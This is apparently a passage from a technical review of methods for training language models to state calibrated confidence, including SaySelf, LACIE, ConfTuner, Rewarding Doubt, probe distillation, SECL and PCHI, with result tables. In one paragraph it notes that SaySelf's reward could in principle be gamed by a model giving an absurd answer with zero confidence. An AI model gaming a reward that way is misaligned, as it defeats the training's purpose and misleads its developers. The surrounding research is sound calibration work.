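### Why the numbers start out near the top

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on eight datasets. The models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often on a multiple of 5. Average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 93.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 6.4%, but its confidence couldn't help identify which answers to check because it was the same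 for all of them.

Newer models still state confidence mostly near the top of the scale, though some do so more than others. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence on them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 94.8% of those were right. It gave another 20 answers a confidence in the eighties, and 65% of those were right, so its lower confidence did go with lower accuracy. Small models do worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

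Asking a model for a number seems to contribute to its overconfidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number. Models also state higher confidence when an answer appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidences for all four options of multiple-choice questions. These should total 100%, but they totalled between 135% and 243% when the user proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own.

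Models may overstate their confidence for more than one reason. They prefer round numbers between 80 and 100, which resembles the way people write about confidence, so they may be imitating their training text. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) add that ordinary pre-training gives a model no feedback on whether its answers are right or how a listener would interpret them. Training on human ratings could provide both kinds of feedback, but they cite evidence that raters penalise hedging.

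A model's token probabilities often imply lower confidence than the model states. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the average confidence from token probabilities. The worst failures came when the model spread its probability over several answers and still stated high confidence. Token probabilities may therefore be a usable signal for training stated confidence.

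### Early targets: self-agreement and a listener

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, took their targets from how often a model agrees with itself. They used 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions typically require combining several facts, and sampled 100 reasoned answers to each. An embedding model grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers then picked a correct answer and counted the $S_c$ samples in its group. The target was

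$$c = \text{round}\left(10 \cdot \frac{S_c}{100}\right),$$

a whole number out of ten. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote a short first-person explanation of what the model seemed unsure about. The model trained to reproduce the correct answer, the explanation and the number.

Xu and colleagues dropped every question that had no correct sample, so this first stage never showed the model a wrong answer with a low number beside it. They say that this kind of training tends to produce similar confidence levels for right and wrong answers. To separate them, they added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answer and a confidence $p$, then receives the reward

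$$R = 1 - 2(y - p)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. This is a rescaled Brier score with the sign reversed, so it is a proper scoring rule for any fixed answer.

The reward has a loophole because the model also chooses the answer. If an answer has probability $\eta$ of being right and the confidence is perfectly calibrated, the expected reward is $1 - 2\eta(1-\eta)$, which equals 1 when the answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could in principle get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. That does not seem to have happened, since versions that another group later retrained stayed about as accurate as the original models. Xu and colleagues' list of training settings does not mention LoRA.

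LACIE defines confidence by its effect on a listener, so tone and detail count as well as numbers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had Mistral 7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They used a second copy of Mistral 7B as the listener and instructed it to pretend to know nothing about the world and accept an answer only if it sounded confident. They blanked out the answer itself, so the listener could judge only the wording.

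They then ranked pairs of responses to the same question. Correct answers that the listener accepted and incorrect answers that it rejected ranked equally highest. Correct answers that it rejected came next, and incorrect answers that it accepted came last. This produced about 14,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the other. They trained the model using rank-16 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form.

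Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured AUROC on the listener's probability of accepting an answer. These are their results for the base models, alongside a version that trained on correctness alone and ignored the listener:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

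The listener accounts for most of the gain, but the same listener model helped create the training data, so the speaker may partly have learned to suit that particular model. A small test with human listeners also pointed to a gain. ECE fell by 7.8 points on average, but this excludes questions on which the model abstained. For Mistral 7B, the share of such questions rose from under 1% to 25%, so the figures before and after training cover different sets of answers.

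*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes all such targets as stand-ins for the real probability. Lin and colleagues gave every question of the same type the same target, although some are harder than others. Agreement between samples takes a lot of computation to measure, is noisy, and can mislead because a model may repeat the same false answer 100 times. LACIE depends on another model's assessment of what sounds confident.

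### ConfTuner's loss

Li and colleagues train the model without target confidence values. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a grader marks the answer right or wrong, and the loss compares the stated confidence with the grade.

The difficulty is that a model writes tokens, whereas the Brier score needs a number. Just before the model writes its confidence, it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner takes only the logits $f_0, \dots, f_N$ of the tokens that stand for confidence levels, and applies softmax to those:

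$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} \exp(f_j)}.$$

Token $i$ stands for a confidence of $i/N$. The loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is the squared error of each level weighted by its probability:

$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, y) = q_0\,(y - 0)^2 + q_1 \left(y - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^2 + \dots + q_N\,(y - 1)^2.$$

Take a scale with only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the answer is wrong, the loss is

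$$0.1 \times 0^2 + 0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.7 \times 1^2 = 0.75.$$

If the answer is right, it is

$$0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.5^2 + 0.7 \times 0^2 = 0.15.$$

The average confidence here is 0.8, so an ordinary Brier score on that average would be 0.64 for a wrong answer and 0.04 for a right one. Both losses are higher by 0.11, which is the variance of the confidence levels under $\mathbf{q}$. The loss therefore penalises a model for spreading its probability over several confidence levels, as well as for having an average confidence far from the outcome.

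Li and colleagues prove that the tokenized Brier score is proper, in the sense that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to the true chance of being right. Call that chance $\eta$. A model that always wrote level $i/N$ would have an expected loss of $(i/N - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$, by the same algebra as for the ordinary Brier score. For any other distribution, the expected loss is an average of these values:

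$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\mathbf{q}, y)] = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\right].$$

This is linear in the token probabilities. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so no distribution can beat a single token with probability 1. The best token is the one that minimises $(i/N - \eta)^2$, which is the level nearest to $\eta$. (If $\eta$ is exactly halfway between two levels, either will do.)

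Suppose the answer in the example has a 60% chance of being right. The model's current distribution then has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.39. The expected loss would be 0.40 if the model always wrote 1, 0.60 if it always wrote 0, and only 0.25 if it always wrote 0.5, the level nearest to 0.6.

A simpler method would be to train the model with ordinary cross-entropy to write "100" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones. On questions the model answers correctly 70% of the time, that loss is lowest when "100" has probability 0.7 and "0" has probability 0.3. A model that always writes its most likely token would then state 100% confidence on all of these questions. Cross-entropy ignores the distance between the two numbers, which the tokenized Brier score takes into account.

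ConfTuner's objective is also similar to that of SaySelf's second stage. The tokenized Brier score is the average penalty for a confidence drawn at random from $\mathbf{q}$, and SaySelf's reward is one minus twice the penalty on a single draw. With the answer held fixed, both objectives have the same optimum. ConfTuner can calculate the average exactly because the confidence is a single token, whereas reinforcement learning has to estimate it from samples.

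The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss but does not guarantee that training will reach it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the optimisation.

### ConfTuner's results

Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B with LoRA at rank 8 and $\alpha = 32$, the same values Kapoor and colleagues used. They put adapters on the query and value matrices in every layer and trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each. Llama learned to write a percentage from 0 to 100, while the other two used a scale from 0 to 9, probably because their tokenizers split a number such as 85 into two tokens.

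The table compares each model's stated confidence before and after tuning. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

| Test set | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Ministral ECE | Ministral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 48.0% → 4.1% | 0.688 → 0.738 | 63.1% → 42.1% | 0.686 → 0.718 | 67.7% → 10.3% | 0.520 → 0.791 |
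| GSM8K | 19.0% → 12.8% | 0.503 → 0.701 | 13.1% → 13.0% | 0.511 → 0.584 | 29.3% → 21.3% | 0.513 → 0.670 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0% → 3.9% | 0.602 → 0.682 | 43.0% → 35.5% | 0.622 → 0.766 | 37.2% → 17.4% | 0.508 → 0.739 |
| StrategyQA | 14.7% → 13.9% | 0.625 → 0.675 | 22.0% → 18.2% | 0.606 → 0.669 | 28.1% → 18.2% | 0.513 → 0.515 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.7% → 19.6% | 0.543 → 0.574 | 47.9% → 34.8% | 0.652 → 0.693 | 57.5% → 27.2% | 0.554 → 0.691 |
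| Average | 27.7% → 10.8% | 0.592 → 0.674 | 37.8% → 28.7% | 0.616 → 0.686 | 43.9% → 18.8% | 0.522 → 0.681 |

ECE falls and AUROC rises in all 15 cases, although two of the changes are negligible (Qwen's ECE on GSM8K and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA). The AUROC gains are more interesting because a strictly increasing rescaling of the old confidence scores could not have produced them. Training used only one of the five datasets.

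Before tuning, however, Ministral's stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance, so almost any use of the information in the model would have improved the ranking. On Llama, P(True) without any training had nearly the same average AUROC as ConfTuner.

After tuning, Qwen fell far short of the calibration the theorem predicts, with an ECE of 42.1% on HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on. It got about 29% of those questions right, so its average confidence was still around 71%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.718, so, like Forecaster C, it ranked its answers usefully but gave badly exaggerated confidence. A simple correction fitted on held-out questions might have fixed much of the exaggeration.

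Li and colleagues also retrained SaySelf and LACIE on the same three models, and tried averaging the stated confidence over three prompts. ConfTuner had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 15 cases and the highest AUROC in 13. The comparison probably overstates ConfTuner's advantage somewhat, because its own developers reran the older methods and because LACIE is designed to affect how confident an answer sounds to a listener, not to produce a written percentage.

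The loss only compares confidence tokens with one another, and nothing in it makes the model state a confidence at all. Tuning sometimes led Llama to leave out the number or repeat itself. Li and colleagues therefore added an ordinary language-modelling term to keep the tuned model close to the original. Its effect on HotpotQA was mixed:

| Model | ECE without → with the term | AUROC without → with the term |
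|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% → 4.1% | 0.704 → 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.1% → 43.6% | 0.718 → 0.724 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.3% → 18.0% | 0.791 → 0.734 |

The regularisation term helps Llama, makes little difference to Qwen and clearly hurts Ministral, so it may not help other models. The main results include the term only for Llama. If Li and colleagues made that choice after seeing these test scores, the HotpotQA figures are slightly too favourable.

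Li and colleagues also prompted the tuned Llama to write its confidence before its answer, which bears on whether the model judges the question or the answer. Average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643, and ECE rose from 10.8% to 17.7%. The model therefore kept about four fifths of its above-chance ranking ability with no written answer to judge, much like the question-only adapters that Xiao and colleagues trained. Some of the loss may reflect the unfamiliar order, since Llama had trained with the answer first.

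### Targets matched to observed accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues kept the idea of copying a target but corrected it first. The procedure for each training question was:

1. Sample ten answers from the model and find the most common one.
2. Compute the agreement score $s$, the share of the ten samples that match it.
3. Look up $a(s)$, the accuracy of the most common answer across all questions in the dataset with the same agreement score.
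4. Train the model to write the most common answer, followed by the confidence $\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05.

The third step matters because a model often repeats the same answer even when it is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%, so the target confidence would be about 0.35 instead of 0.8. Training on the raw agreement scores produced much worse calibration. The model was also trained on its own most common answer, right or wrong, so its training data included wrong answers paired with low confidence, which SaySelf's first stage did not allow.

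The noise addresses the bunching. Ten samples can produce only 11 different agreement scores, so without noise a model might learn to write only the 11 matching confidence values. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 81 different values after training with noise and 12 after training without it. But ECE and AUROC hardly changed, so the finer scale did not carry measurably more information.

The researchers tuned GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's service and Llama 3.1 70B through Fireworks.ai, and do not say whether either service used LoRA, so their results are evidence about training on confidence targets but not necessarily about LoRA. The table shows models tested on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. The last column gives the AUROC of the agreement score itself, which requires ten samples per question.

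| Model and test set | ECE | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.86 |
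| Llama 3.1 70B, TriviaQA | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.80 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, Steyvers and colleagues estimate an overall change of −0.57 in ECE (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.54) and +0.17 in AUROC (0.14 to 0.20). For Llama, the simple averages of the changes are about −0.42 and +0.15, with almost no improvement in ranking on TriviaQA.

The drop in ECE partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They removed a large share of the questions with perfect agreement to get a more even spread of agreement scores. This made the test sets harder, which raises an overconfident model's ECE. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right 84% of the time in the full set but 56% of the time in the test set. Its average stated confidence before tuning was about 90%, so on the full set its ECE would probably have started far below 0.41.

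The rise in AUROC is harder to explain away. After tuning, the single confidence number that GPT-4.1-mini writes ranks answers nearly as well as agreement among ten samples does on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and slightly better on TriviaQA. The model has learned to predict from one pass roughly how much its samples would have agreed. For Llama, tuning closes less of the gap to sampling, especially on MMLU-Pro.

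This may be harder with smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a pre-registered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own answers agree with each other. The planned experiment gave a negative result, and the positive result came from a post hoc analysis.

### Rewarding the number directly

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, treat confidence as a bet. The model answers a question and writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which stands for a probability $p$. Its reward is

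$$R = \begin{cases} \log p & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ \log(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This is the logarithmic scoring rule, the negative of cross-entropy. If the answer has probability $\eta$ of being right, the expected reward is $\eta \log p + (1-\eta)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\eta}{p} - \frac{1-\eta}{1-p},$$

which is zero only at $p = \eta$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this point is the maximum.

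The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. Since $\log 0$ is negative infinity, the researchers clip $p$ to between 0.001 and 0.999. Raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 then gains about 0.10 if the answer is right and loses about 4.6 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds about 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95%.

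Bani-Harouni and colleagues split each training step in two so that the model cannot raise its score by changing its answer, as SaySelf's reward allowed. The model first writes its answer, which then becomes a fixed part of the input, and the reward applies only to the confidence tokens. The model loses 3 points for a reply in the wrong format, while ordinary rewards range from −1 to 1.

They trained LoRA adapters on a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that SaySelf also used. They repeated the experiment on four other models. Training and testing both used TriviaQA, with separate questions:

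| Model | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of a frozen-model probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.6% → 2.3% | 0.586 → 0.859 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% → 2.6% | 0.677 → 0.879 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.3% → 14.8% | 0.598 → 0.907 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2% → 13.0% | 0.582 → 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.1% → 9.2% | 0.562 → 0.865 | 0.869 |

These are large gains in ranking. On Llama 3 8B, the tuned model's stated confidence also ranked answers better than the agreement between ten sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.821. After tuning, the model used a wider range of scores that included low numbers, where before it had mostly written 8 or higher.

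The results don't establish that reinforcement learning, used in Rewarding Doubt, works better than ConfTuner's direct loss. ConfTuner raised Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC on TriviaQA only to 0.682, but it was trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, while Rewarding Doubt was trained on TriviaQA itself. The two groups also graded answers differently. In both papers, the Qwen models remained the worst calibrated after tuning, even though both losses are proper, and neither paper explains why.

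Training can also improve stated confidence on tasks harder than trivia. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several correct answers, AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695 and ECE fell from 53.2% to 8.2%.

The probe in the table's last column had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on all five models but ranked answers less well on four of them. However, the two methods were scored on different answers, because the probe's prompt did not ask for a confidence. Qwen2.5 3B got 25% of the questions right with the probe's prompt and 42% with Rewarding Doubt's. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say their results support the idea that the model already holds information about whether its answers are true, and that fine-tuning lets it turn this information into an accurate number.

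## Whether the signal is already in the model

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives a model a way to express information it already has. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, go further and call bad stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". On this view, training on graded answers teaches a model very little about which of its answers are right, and mainly connects a signal already inside the model to the confidence it states. If so, some measurement on the untuned model should rank its answers about as well as the tuned model's confidence does.

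### How the gain depends on the baseline

ConfTuner nearly meets this condition. In an appendix, Li and colleagues compared their tuned Llama 3.1 8B with P(True) from the untuned model. They also froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state, the vector from which it predicts the next token. Every row of the table except the last gives AUROC.

| Test set | Stated confidence, untuned | P(True), untuned | Classifier on frozen model | ConfTuner |
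|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.503 | 0.703 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | 0.602 | 0.775 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| StrategyQA | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.675 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.543 | 0.519 | 0.563 | 0.574 |
| Average | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Average ECE | 27.7% | 34.3% | 13.1% | 10.8% |

Tuning raises the average AUROC by 0.082 over stated confidence but only 0.005 over P(True), which is well ahead of the tuned model on TriviaQA. The frozen classifier achieves nearly four fifths of the gain over stated confidence. ConfTuner has a far lower ECE than P(True), but the comparison doesn't apply temperature scaling to P(True). Scaling with a single temperature might have removed much of that error without changing the ranking.

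The baseline also varies between studies of the same model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.462 for the P(True) of Llama 3.1 8B on open-ended MMLU, so their calibration tuning appears to add about 0.25. Their questions, prompts and training differed from ConfTuner's, but most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the untuned model's score.

Results for other models are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that in small Qwen models before tuning, the normalised probability of "Yes" only weakly indicated whether an answer was correct. After tuning, its AUROC was about 0.75. An undated Nous Research forum post, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, describes LoRA calibration tuning of Phi-4 on about 20,000 examples. In preliminary tests, the tuned confidence was not substantially better than the baselines.

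### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If the signal exists, it's puzzling that stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a vector of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe is a method for finding a direction in that space along which the vectors vary with a chosen quantity.

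Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict the model's accuracy on a question, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate itself. Both probes read the activations at the end of the prompt. On held-out questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance for Qwen2.5 7B, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

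They then compared the two directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. On its own this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular too. Miao and Ungar therefore also extracted ten directions for each quantity and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets. So the parts of the activations that predict accuracy and stated confidence overlap little more than they would by chance.

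In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues similarly found that a single linear feature governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that it correlates only moderately with the uncertainty in what the model says.

Miao and Ungar used their finding to correct stated confidence without fine-tuning. The accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem. They then shift the model's activations along the confidence direction by the amount that should make it state that estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

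In this procedure, the probe sets the confidence number and the steering makes the model write it. A low ECE therefore shows that the probe is well calibrated and that steering easily changes the model's stated confidence. It doesn't establish that the model could have produced the number on its own. Miao and Ungar report no AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unknown. Their probe also uses activations from before the model has written an answer, so it can only estimate how hard the question is for the model.

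They also report an effect they call reasoning contamination. To measure it, they used simpler directions, each the difference between average activations in high and low cases. The accuracy and confidence directions were mildly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine of up to 0.26) and strongly opposed when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution (down to −0.63). The name may be misleading, because the joint prompt asks for the confidence first and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to be enough to cause the effect.

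### Training the model to state a probe's output

A more direct test is to train the model to state the confidence that a probe reads from its activations. The failed experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* led Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, to this test. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on TriviaQA. A linear probe reached 0.805 on the last layer and 0.837 on a middle one, so the stated confidence had plenty of room to improve.

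Cacioli's planned experiment trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on self-agreement targets, using only questions whose most common answer was right. This left almost no low targets, much as in SaySelf's first stage, and AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control run with the same answers but with confidence targets shuffled between questions reached only 0.501, so fine-tuning without informative targets did not improve ranking. The successful model almost always wrote 5% or 95%, so it worked more like a yes-or-no classifier than a forecaster.

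Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, replaced the self-agreement targets with a probe's output, in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's hidden states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
2. Use the probe to give each training answer a continuous score.
3. Train LoRA adapters so that the model writes this score as its confidence.

The adapters go on the attention key and output matrices and on all the feed-forward matrices. The query and value matrices stay frozen, whereas ConfTuner adapts them.

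Cacioli tried this on eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99% before tuning, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on every model except Qwen 72B. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence after tuning recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Over six training runs per model, the AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

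The recovery percentages are harder to interpret than the AUROCs. If they are plain ratios of AUROCs, they overstate recovery, since chance level (0.5) would count as 60% of 0.83. A recovery above 100% also counts slightly against the readout view, because a model that only reported the probe's signal should not beat the probe. The probe may have missed information that the adapters could reach in other layers, or the training may have averaged out some of the probe's errors.

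The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters, where Cacioli needed two stages of training to close 66% of the gap to the probe. Even this result, an AUROC of 0.797, was computed from the probabilities of the confidence tokens rather than the confidence number in the text.

Cacioli also tested where the change takes effect, using activation patching, which copies activations at one position from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match. Patching the position just before the confidence number transferred the effect at a rate of 91% in one direction and 89% in the other. Patching a position in the middle of the question did no better than chance. This supports the idea that the fault lies in how information reaches the confidence number. However, 17% of the answers also changed, so the patching affected more than confidence, and the test does not identify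 which components carry the information.

All of this comes from a single preprint, but it is the best evidence that LoRA can carry a known internal signal to the output with little loss in how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Distilling P(True) into stated confidence

A probe needs graded answers, so the grades still reach the model indirectly. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, avoid using grades by making the model's own P(True) the teacher. Their method, SECL, trains the model on users' questions while it is in use.

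Raw P(True) tends to be too high, because a model is inclined to agree with any answer put in front of it. SECL therefore asks the same true-or-false question about $K$ alternatives $d_1, \dots, d_K$, which are either the other options or four plausible answers that the model makes up. The teacher's confidence in the answer $a$ is

$$c^* = \frac{\exp(P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau)}{\exp(P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(P_{\text{True}}(d_k)/\tau)},$$

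where $\tau$ is a temperature that Hedna and colleagues set for each model.

SECL then nudges the stated confidence $c$ towards $c^*$. The target is

$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \cdot \text{clip}(c^* - c,\, -0.15,\, 0.15),$$

where the clip function limits the difference to at most 0.15 either way. If the model states 0.9 and the teacher gives 0.3, the difference of −0.6 becomes −0.15, and the target is 0.825. Rank-8 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of the last four to eight layers learn to reduce the squared distance to this target. To save computation, SECL trains in bursts of 50 questions, which begin when the kind of question seems to change.

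Hedna and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC Challenge (school science). Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

| Model | Stated confidence, untuned | Teacher | Stated confidence after SECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.510, 17.0% | 0.694, 6.5% | 0.587, 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684, 22.5% | 0.718, 12.0% | 0.643, 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.558, 25.6% | 0.650, 14.1% | 0.548, 5.6% |
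| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.600, 25.1% | 0.675, 15.4% | 0.521, 11.0% |

SECL has a lower ECE than its teacher on all four models, and Hedna and colleagues say it surpasses its own supervision signal. But it ranks right answers above wrong ones less well than the teacher on every model, and less well than the model's original stated confidence on three of the four. Phi's Brier score after SECL is 0.251, marginally worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time. Hedna and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for Phi and Llama 3.1 8B in their limitations section.

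Clipping may explain much of the loss. A gap of 0.2 and a gap of 0.6 both move the target by 0.075, so the targets train the student to be less confident but carry little information about how much less on each question. The teacher's values are also low by construction. With four options and $\tau = 0.7$, the value used for Llama 3.2 3B, $c^*$ cannot exceed 0.58, even if P(True) is 1 for the answer and 0 for the others. An overconfident model can satisfy most such targets by lowering its confidence on every question. A shortage of training examples is a less likely cause, because training on every question raised the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B only from 0.587 to 0.593.

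Both this method and Cacioli's use LoRA to teach a model a signal from its own internals, but only one of them preserved the ranking. A useful signal inside the model therefore does not guarantee that tuning will bring it out. Some models may not have the signal in this form. For Qwen2.5 3B, Hedna and colleagues found the teacher worse than untuned stated confidence at every temperature they tried, and they chose their four main models because the teacher was better calibrated on those models.

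### Correcting confidence with the weights frozen

If the fault lies only in the readout, a small change in the right place should fix it without fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ConfTuner, tested this in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* using probe-conditioned head intervention (PCHI). They had Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B solve maths problems and end each reply with a field stating "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. They measured confidence as the normalised probability of "yes".

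Qwen wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems, right or wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on a middle layer to recognise the wrong answers among these, using the fixed text between the answer and the confidence field. When the probe's estimate $s$ that a confident answer is wrong reaches 0.5, PCHI rescales the output $z_h$ of each attention head $h$ in the next four layers:

$$z'_h = \bigl(1 + (g_h - 1)\,s\bigr)\, z_h.$$

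Each head has one learned coefficient $g_h$, and a coefficient of 1 leaves the head unchanged. Qwen has 128 coefficients and Gemma has 32. Below the threshold, $s$ is set to zero and the model runs unchanged. The answer is already written by this point, so it does not change.

| Intervention | Qwen3 4B ECE | Qwen3 4B AUROC | Gemma 3 4B ECE | Gemma 3 4B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 0.665 | 26.3% | 0.768 |
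| At the last token before "yes" or "no" | 11.7% | 0.903 | 16.9% | 0.817 |
| At the five tokens before that | 9.2% | 0.911 | 23.6% | 0.821 |

At the last token, PCHI changed 82% of Qwen's wrong "yes" replies to "no", and 11% of its correct ones. For Gemma, the figures were 53% and 12%. Shifting all activations along a single average direction had almost no effect on either model.

PCHI raised Qwen's AUROC by about 0.24 using only a linear probe and 128 coefficients, while ConfTuner's average gain was at most 0.16 on any of its three models. So few parameters cannot store much knowledge of mathematics, so most of the information behind PCHI's gain must already have been in the activations. It is less clear whether the model could use that information itself to set its confidence, because the probe's score directly controls the intervention. The training and test problems also came from the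 same collection, so the probe may have learned which types of problem each model tends to fail.

### Where frozen features fall short

Kapoor and colleagues reply that frozen features are not enough for open-ended questions, where their probe did clearly worse than the LoRA adapters. ConfTuner suggests this is because a classifier can use only what the final hidden state contains, whereas training the model itself can make it keep information it would otherwise discard.

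ConfTuner's experiment supports this only weakly. The frozen classifier trails the tuned model by 0.018 on average. Starting the classifier from random weights, instead of from the model's own output matrix, lowers its AUROC by 0.022. The starting point therefore matters more than freezing the model, and a better-trained classifier might close the gap.

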